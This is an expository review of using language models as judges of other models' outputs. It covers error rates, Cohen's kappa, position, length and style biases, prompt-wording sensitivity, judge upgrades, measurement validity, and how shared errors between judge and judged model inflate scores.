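# Language Models as Judges of Other Models: Shared Errors, Combined Classifiers and Disagreement Between Them

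## Model judges, written rules and how their errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that, after training on a great deal of text, writes text in reply to a prompt. People who build or study these models need to know how often the replies are right, harmful or evasive, but a single test can produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read. A second language model therefore does much of the grading, following instructions that come with each reply. This second model is called the judge, and the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge is one kind of classifier, which is any procedure that labels an output. Another kind is a few lines of hand-written code that search for a phrase.

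The use of language models as judges spread quickly after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared how OpenAI's GPT-4 and people judged chatbot replies. Human ratings were slow and expensive to collect, and nobody could write a fixed set of rules for a program to grade open-ended answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The paper also reported several biases, such as a preference for whichever answer came first.

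Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) now routinely rely on judges. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember what happened earlier in a long task, uses the open model Qwen3-32B to mark every answer. In safety testing, judges decide whether a reply breaks a safety policy, and Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) examined four judges on safety benchmarks in *Judge Reliability Harness*. Judges also supply rewards in training, where a model learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a recipe that uses a model-based checker both to reward the model during training and to grade it afterwards. If such a checker consistently makes the same mistake, the model's final score could rise without any improvement in its mathematics.

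### What a judge receives and returns

A judge takes something to assess, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer already established as correct. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes these inputs and outputs in general form.

In pointwise judging, the judge rates one reply at a time. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge receives a question and a response and is told to explain its reasoning before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two replies to the same question and returns "A", "B" or a tie. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth,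 but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between replies and that its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

In a newer variant, the judge gets a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient to see a doctor today", and answers yes or no to each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method is used in benchmarks of medical chat and research replication, and in training rewards. Every question can have its own criteria, and the judge no longer has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. Yes-or-no labels are also the easiest to check, because each is either right or wrong.

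### One reply and three classifiers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a jammed padlock on a garden shed. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry you're locked out. I cannot see the padlock, but most of them open if you do the following," and then gives usable instructions. A researcher wants to know whether this reply is a refusal.

A written rule searches the text for fixed phrases. The list that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has 31 of them, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The padlock reply contains both, so the rule labels it a refusal. A trained classifier is a model adjusted using many replies that people have labelled. If those examples included apologies followed by real help, it will probably label the padlock reply as compliance. The third option is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that explains what counts as a refusal. A capable model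 should also label the reply as compliance, and may add a sentence explaining why.

The rule takes almost no compute to run, gives the same label every time, and its labels are easy to explain. Its weakness is that it matches wording without regard to meaning. *PL-Guard* (2026), which proposes a safety filter for language models, reports results from a phrase rule but cautions that such a rule can count caveats and hedged answers as partial refusals. Rules for grading mathematics, which compare a model's final answer with the answer key, have a similar problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

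Trained classifiers can be very good at the task they learned and poor at a similar one. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, found that the best model with extra training on human refusal labels scored 83.8% on its measure of agreement with people, while two ready-made safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, scored 40.8% and 37.2%. A prompted model needs no training examples, and its user can change the task by rewriting the prompt. The two kinds overlap, because many trained classifiers are themselves language models further trained as judges.

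### True labels and the two kinds of error

Saying that the rule got the padlock reply wrong requires a true label, meaning the label an output should get under a stated definition. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 label thousands of replies as compliance, refusal or ambiguous, using written criteria for borderline cases. A disclaimer followed by the content the user asked for counts as compliance. A vague deflection with no substance counts as a refusal even if it contains no refusing words, and so does a reply that addresses a harmful request but omits the specifics anyone could act on. Another team could reasonably count that last case as compliance, which would change the reply's true label.

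In practice, an answer key or careful human review stands in for the true label, and this substitute can be unreliable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite agreement of only 66% and 63% between human annotators on two well-known sets of preference judgements in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Labels are usually more reliable for questions with a definite answer.

When the true labels are known, a two-by-two table shows how many of a yes-or-no judge's verdicts were right and wrong, and of which kind. The figures below are invented, for a judge that grades 1,000 answers, half of which are correct.

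| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Judge rejects | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 150 wrong answers that the judge accepted are false positives, and the 50 right answers that it rejected are false negatives. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts: 450 of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects: 350 of 500, or 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write these as probabilities, with $Z$ for the true label, $\hat{Z}$ for the judge's label and 1 for "correct":

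$$q_1 = \Pr(\hat{Z}=1 \mid Z=1), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(\hat{Z}=0 \mid Z=0).$$

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Of the 600 answers that the judge accepted, 450 were right, so its precision is 75%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends heavily on how common right answers are. If the same judge graded 1,000 answers of which only 100 were right, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would accept 90 right answers and 270 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 25%. The judge would give the model a score of 36%, when the true score is 10%.

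Which label counts as "positive" is a convention. In grading, it is usually "correct". In a search for refusals, it is "refusal", so a false positive is a helpful reply wrongly labelled as a refusal.

Real judges often err more in one direction than the other, which an overall agreement figure doesn't show. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on a model's answers to questions about statutes. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, for an overall agreement of 88.3%. The judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that the humans rejected. Its sensitivity was therefore 85% and its specificity about 97%. The judge was strict, rejecting answers that people considered correct though underspecified. The model scored 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the human raters.

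### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement has another defect: two classifiers can agree a great deal by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ for the observed share of cases on which two classifiers agree, and $P_e$ for the share on which they would agree by chance, *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) gives the standard formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. $P_e$ is how often the two classifiers would agree if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other.

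The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose human reviewers label 60 of 1,000 replies harmful and a judge flags 50, but only 5 of those are among the reviewers' 60. Both label another 895 replies harmless, so they agree on 900 of 1,000, or 90%. By chance, both would label a reply harmful with probability 0.06 × 0.05 and harmless with probability 0.94 × 0.95, which adds up to 0.896. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.04. The judge found only 5 of the 60 harmful replies, and nearly all of the agreement was on harmless ones.

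*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The models' kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of whether language models will produce toxin sequences on request, directly compares a rule, a trained classifier and a prompted model. Two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models as refusal or compliance. They agreed with a kappa of 0.81 and settled their differences by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant replies. The three classifiers performed as follows on these replies, with "refusal" as the positive label.

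| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa with human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rule (HarmBench list) | 56.4% | 96.2% | 93.0% | 0.54 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 89.4% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| Trained judge (from SORRY-Bench) | 92.6% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 0.80 |

The rule missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language that matched nothing on the list. It made the kind of error *PL-Guard* warns about, wrongly flagging a compliant reply, only four times. Which error is more common depends on how the tested models phrase their replies, so a rule's error rates on one set of models are a poor guide to its error rates on another.

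GPT-4o had the highest kappa, but the study used the trained judge because there were about 20,000 replies to label and GPT-4o cost money for each one. The choice seems defensible, though it lowered specificity, since the trained judge mislabelled 13 compliant replies as refusals and GPT-4o mislabelled only two. Their sensitivity differed by three replies, which is too few to rank them on that measure.

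### Judging with and without a reference answer

Deciding whether a reply means the same thing as a reference answer is usually much easier for a judge than working out whether the reply is correct without one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the difference on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They used Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa and on the same scale. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), scored 0.72 against the true labels when it judged alone and 0.98 when it had the reference. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference, so on these questions having the reference helped more than being several hundred times larger.

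Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that a wrong solution could mislead GPT-4 even on a problem it solved correctly on its own. In a test on ten math questions, each judged with its two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references also raised average agreement between pairs of judges, from 76.6% to 81.4% across 11 open models.

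Some tasks have no usable reference answer. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, infinitely many answers are correct, and checking the reply for a loop is simpler than comparing it with a reference network. A reference can also be wrong. *AMA-Bench* checked its judge on 300 answers and found it 92.67% accurate, but the human labellers saw the same reference answers as the judge. The figure therefore measures how well the judge compares answers with the references, and would not reflect errors in the references themselves.

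A judge may also fail to use the reference it has. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four question sets with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference provided. Each judge saw one reply that matched the new reference and one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, typically because it rejected replies that matched the reference. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the replacement was an answer that the judge itself would have given, the drop almost disappeared, which suggests that the judge's own knowledge caused it, rather than difficulty with the instructions.

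This test is somewhat artificial, since a judge that ignores a false reference answer is in a sense right about the world. The practical danger is that the reference answer is correct and the judge's knowledge is outdated or mistaken. A judge that overrides the reference answer in that case will reject the right answer, and it may accept a wrong one that it would have given itself.

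## Consistency, agreement with people and correctness

Calling a judge "reliable" can mean that it gives the same verdict when asked twice, that it agrees with human raters, or that its verdicts are right. A judge that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but any other judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured consistency, agreement with people and correctness. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot replies with expert human votes, so it measures agreement with people. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one reply is marked as better. To measure consistency, they gave 17 of the judges the same pairs three to five times,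 with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero. They then computed Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that can compare more than two sets of labels.

| Judge | Agreement with itself (MT-Bench, alpha) | Agreement with people (MT-Bench, kappa) | Correctness (JudgeBench, kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 (1st of 17) | 0.406 (18th of 21) | 0.289 (19th of 21) |
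| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 (8th) | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 (17th) | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 (3rd) | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent of the 17 judges but among the least often correct. Llama 3.3 70B matched 84.1% of the human votes on MT-Bench but only 66.4% of the correctness labels on JudgeBench, where guessing would match about 50%. Minimax M2.7 was the least consistent judge and matched slightly fewer human votes than Llama (82.8%), but it matched 86.8% of the correctness labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on all three measures, so they don't necessarily trade off against each other. Where possible, the researchers turned off built-in reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, and those judges might score differently with it on.

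### Raw agreement beside kappa

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement overstated kappa for every judge on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.8% to 85.1% | 0.376 to 0.511 | about 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 64.5% to 96.4% | 0.271 to 0.875 | about 24 points |
| RewardBench | 82.9% to 95.6% | 0.616 to 0.898 | about 10 points |

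Chance agreement can't explain most of the large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though the paper attributes the gap to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 84.9%. With two equally common labels, that corresponds to a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.70, and with three the kappa would be higher. The reported kappa is 0.511. Ties are the most likely explanation, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, part of the gap reflects how badly judges predict when people will call a tie. On RewardBench, which has no ties, correcting for chance alone would give Gemini 3.1 Pro a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

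The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark, with 11 of the 21 moving by four or more places. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but in the paper's table of ranks Llama 3.3 70B fell by 15, from 5th to 20th. Some of these shifts mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. JudgeBench separates the judges much better. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, and 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

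### Position

A judge has position bias if an answer's position in the prompt affects the verdict. To test for it, a researcher shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. A judge that responds only to content will pick the same answer both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs, but it had a flip rate of 18.9% on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Both results can hold because repeated runs measure stability, and a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly stable. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly had an alpha of 0.988 and a flip rate of 12.2%. A team that checked only whether its judge repeated itself would have rated both models very highly.

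A judge's flips don't always favour one position. Minimax M2.7 had a flip rate of 18.1% on MT-Bench, nearly the same as Qwen's, but its flips favoured the first and second positions about equally, and some were probably just inconsistency. Norman and colleagues measure position preference separately, as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer. This score was 0.020 for Minimax and 0.192 for Qwen. Without ties, the score cannot exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen's does. Either ties or an undescribed step in the calculation must explain this, so the flip rates are safer to rely on.

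Position seems to matter more when the question is hard for the judge. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had flip rates of about 2% on JudgeBench, lower than on MT-Bench.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used a different test. Each judge saw two identical answers, so any preference had to come from position, and the judge could declare a tie. This isolates the effect of position but leaves out the case that matters in practice, where two different answers are close in quality and their order decides the verdict.

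Position bias also affects pointwise grading. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) showed that when a rubric lists several possible scores, judges tend to favour scores at particular places in the list.

### Length and style

Length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer often contains more information. Soumik built 50 pairs in which the second version was about 2.8 times as long as the first but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter, so a judge with no preference scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) favoured the padded version, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12). In another 25 pairs, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the full answer at least 88% of the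 time, so they could all recognise a more complete answer.

Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and concluded that length bias had become very small. They used ordinary pairs, in which length and quality vary together, so the correlations don't show what a judge would do if only length changed. Soumik's test is better evidence on that question, though it has only 50 pairs and a single model wrote the padding.

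To test for style bias, Soumik compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. It was larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama. Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Some preference for markdown may be justified because formatting can make an answer easier to read. Two raters are very few, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

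GPT-4o was less neutral in a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. According to an earlier abstract of the work, *Auditing the Judge*, the researchers looked for features that recur in cases where judges and people disagree. They then took cases where the two agreed, rewrote an answer to add one such feature, and recorded whether the verdict changed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 28.6% on average across the judges. A professional tone reversed 15.4% on average, and technical jargon 8.3%. Changing only the length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o was close to neutral on both markdown and length in Soumik's tests, so a good result on one version of a feature is weak evidence about another. Rewriting an answer as a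 comprehensive list may also change more than its layout.

### Attempts to remove the biases

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. One was a plain prompt, which served as the baseline. The others were:

- asking in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict
- asking one model three times and taking the majority verdict
- asking models from different companies
- giving the judge a rubric with five criteria
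- requiring step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- supplying a reference answer
- a low-cost combination of rubric, reasoning and both orders
- a fuller combination.

The low-cost combination worked best on a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with human votes, this time counting ties, rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

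Results were different on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Presenting the answers in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because conflicting verdicts were all recorded as ties and a tie was always wrong. Recording conflicts as ties is therefore sensible where real ties are common, but it lowers accuracy when every question has a right answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%.

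A method can also improve agreement without reducing bias. The low-cost combination that brought Claude Sonnet 4 much closer to the human votes also raised its markdown score slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds a misleading feature to pairs with a known correct answer and counts how often the judge still picks the correct answer, which would catch some failures of this kind.

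### The wording of the judge's prompt

Researchers can also vary the instructions while keeping the answers fixed. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took published judge prompts and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. For example, one paraphrase of "Is the response understandable?" asked whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers rated the versions as largely equivalent. Five models then applied them to tasks from 12 datasets.

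To interpret a drop in agreement, one needs to know how often the judge disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same. Over five runs with an unchanged prompt, agreement was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. People who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. The paper's text gives the judges' agreement across the paraphrases as 0.24, while its breakdown by task averages 0.40, and both figures are far below the two baselines. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, and among the lowest, at 0.28, for open-ended quality scores.

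Changing the wording of the judges' prompts sometimes changed which model ranked first. When the judges scored four models on the correctness of their answers to reading questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between prompts. In one set of dialogue ratings, no positions changed, although agreement on individual scores was poor. This is probably because rankings depend on how far apart the models are as well as on how noisy the judge is. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, so the order of closely matched models would change easily.

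Rephrasing the prompt changed the scores of many individual answers but hardly affected overall agreement with people. On three datasets with human ratings, the best prompt's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's. Validating a single prompt by its correlation with human ratings therefore would not show how much individual scores depend on its wording.

The size of the effect is still unsettled. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 judges on 880 items, also compared agreement after rewording with each judge's agreement with itself. Agreement was lower after rewording on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the other three.

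### Replacing one judge with another

When a team upgrades its judge, a model's score may change even though the model's answers have not. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied upgrades to larger models (Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and to newer releases (MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). Each judge labelled four datasets, including LLMBar and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot replies.

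Most upgrades made no clear difference. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and both compared the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between those two versions. The smaller one scored slightly below chance, as one might expect when the worse answer is designed to look attractive. No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 76.9% and the 1.7-billion version 77.9%.

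GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on the Arena votes, so no judge was best on all three. On LLMBar, the more accurate judges were also less biased. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models, and adding a fixed piece of harmless padding also changed fewer of their verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 still changed about one verdict in seven when the answers were swapped.

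Yang and colleagues also asked the same judge several times, with some randomness, and took a majority vote. For the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The extra votes helped little because the judge mostly repeated its mistakes, and voting can only correct errors that vary from one run to the next.

### What agreement with people can establish

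Chehbouni and colleagues describe these problems using measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure abstract things such as democracy or intelligence. A researcher starts with a broad concept, defines the property to be measured (the construct), designs a procedure for scoring it, and then obtains the scores. Random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, makes the procedure unreliable. Systematic error, which pushes scores the same way each time, makes it invalid because the scores no longer reflect the construct.

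Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before showing that the judges were valid. Early studies mostly checked whether judges' scores correlated with human ratings. This kind of evidence, called convergent validity, supports a new measure only if the older one is sound. They doubt that human ratings of text meet this condition, since studies often define their criteria vaguely or not at all. Their example is SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. Its raters scored "fluency" from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Of three papers that tested judges against those ratings, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used its own. The judges also used different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and saw one or two summaries at a time. These differences make a correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings hard to interpret.

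They also argue that judges may respond to something other than what they are meant to measure. They cite work in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to label it harmless. Such a judge could still agree with people on most ordinary replies, because replies that apologise are usually harmless refusals.

Human raters are imperfect too, so one can argue that a judge should not be held to a higher standard than a person. There is good evidence that judges meet this standard on some datasets, but they fall short on others. Besides the early result for GPT-4 on chatbot replies, Yang and colleagues found that the best judge on a set of technical answers had a kappa of 0.620 with the human labels, against 0.562 between the humans. On PandaLM, however, the best judge reached 0.753 and the humans 0.920.

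If a judge agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other, it could be used instead of hiring one more rater from the same group, for the same kind of question, without lowering agreement. This doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than people, even when its kappa is higher than theirs. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three raters, whether or not the majority is right. Matching human agreement also doesn't show that the judge's mistakes are as harmless as a rater's. Different people's biases partly cancel out when many people rate, but a single judge that favors lists will favor them in every reply it grades.

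A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people did the rating. *Jury Duty* (Joty, 2026) describes a benchmark of images and prompts about food, fashion and architecture, rated by one group of people in a US context and another in a mainland Chinese one. Members of each group agreed well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12, so no judge could match both.

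A judge can also agree with people by relying on surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Matching some of these votes may therefore be little evidence that a judge can assess content.

Chen and colleagues propose testing validity directly, with two kinds of edit. One leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and the other makes a small change that should alter it. Writing $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict on a text $x$ and $T$ for an edit, they define

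$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that preserve the correct verdict},$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that change it}.$$

Tests of position, length and style bias measure only $S$. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would score a perfect 1 on $S$ and 0 on $R$. The researchers tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. At settings that kept $S$ high, averaging 0.945, $R$ was only 0.319. The judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", than edits that made it more certain, such as changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves".

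## How a judge comes to share the errors of the model it grades

Suppose a language model, if asked, would wrongly say that a certain drug is safe to take with grapefruit juice. If a chatbot tells a user the same thing and the model judges that reply without a reference answer, it will probably accept the reply. Asking the judge again or rewording the prompt is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the judge will tend to repeat it. The judge would probably also mark a correct warning about the juice as wrong.

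A shared error is a case that the judge and the judged model get wrong in the same way, which benefits the judged model. Position, length and style can mislead a judge whichever model wrote the reply, but shared errors depend on the pairing of judge and model. The same judge can therefore be fairly accurate on one model's answers and poor on another's.

### How much shared errors inflate a score

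In the simplest version of this mechanism, each question has one correct answer, and the judge accepts a reply only if it matches the answer that the judge would give. The judged model's true score counts the questions that both models get right, plus those that only the judged model gets right. The judge's score for it counts the questions that both get right, plus those on which both give the same wrong answer. The difference between the two scores is the inflation, the amount by which the judge overstates the model's accuracy:

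$$\text{inflation} = \Pr(\text{both give the same wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

In the invented example below, a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly grades two models, one 60% accurate and the other 90%. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Share of all questions | 60% accurate model | 90% accurate model |
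|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 78% |
| Only the judge right | 24% | 2% |
| Only the model right | 4% | 12% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 65.6% | 82.8% |
| Inflation | +5.6 points | −7.2 points |

The models' accuracies differ by 30 points, but the judge's scores for them differ by only 17.2. The judge accepts 24% of the weaker model's wrong answers (9.6 out of 40) and 48% of the stronger model's (4.8 out of 10), so its specificity is 76% for the weaker model and 52% for the stronger. A team that measured specificity on the weaker model's answers would overestimate it for the stronger model by 24 points.

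All of the inflation comes from questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Write $e$ for the share of such questions. Among them, let $s$ be the share on which the judged model repeats the judge's wrong answer, and $r$ the share on which the judged model is right. Then

$$\text{inflation} = e\,(s - r).$$

This is 0.2 × (0.48 − 0.20) for the weaker model and 0.2 × (0.24 − 0.60) for the stronger one. A judge of this kind inflates a model's score when, on the questions the judge gets wrong, the model repeats the judge's mistake more often than it answers correctly.

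A judge that grades by matching answers to its own would rarely inflate a model's score if the two models' errors were unrelated. Suppose the questions have four options, models pick among the wrong ones at random, and the judge is 80% accurate. A model that is 60% accurate would then be right on 60% of the questions the judge got wrong and would repeat the judge's answer on about 13% of them, so the judge would understate its accuracy by 9.3 points. Under these assumptions, the judge would inflate a model's score only if the model's accuracy were below 25%, which is worse than guessing. If such a judge inflates the score of a model that does better than guessing, their errors must coincide more often than they would by chance.

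The same inference doesn't hold for every judge. Lee and colleagues point out that a judge that accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at fixed rates will score weak models too high and strong models too low, even if its errors are random.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same questions. The first, run by the company Hugging Face, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second, Stanford's Helm, supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

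When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

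A regression then related each pair's agreement to the features of the two models. On Hugging Face, a shared company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate. The coefficients imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

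These figures don't establish why the answers coincide. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options may be closer to the truth than others and so attract the better models. A judge would still accept such an answer, so the practical problem is the same. If the answer key is wrong, however, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that every model answered D, although the key listed B.

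The researchers also tested a task that was not multiple choice, asking 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. This evidence is weaker, because any quirk in the human ratings would look like an error that all the models shared.

To study judging, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on Helm, treated its answers as the answer key and rescored the other models against them, which is the matching rule described above. Each judge systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Some inflated the accuracy of models from their own company especially. The simulation measures the effect of coinciding answers, but because no judge read a reply or gave a verdict, it does not show how closely a prompted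 judge follows the matching rule.

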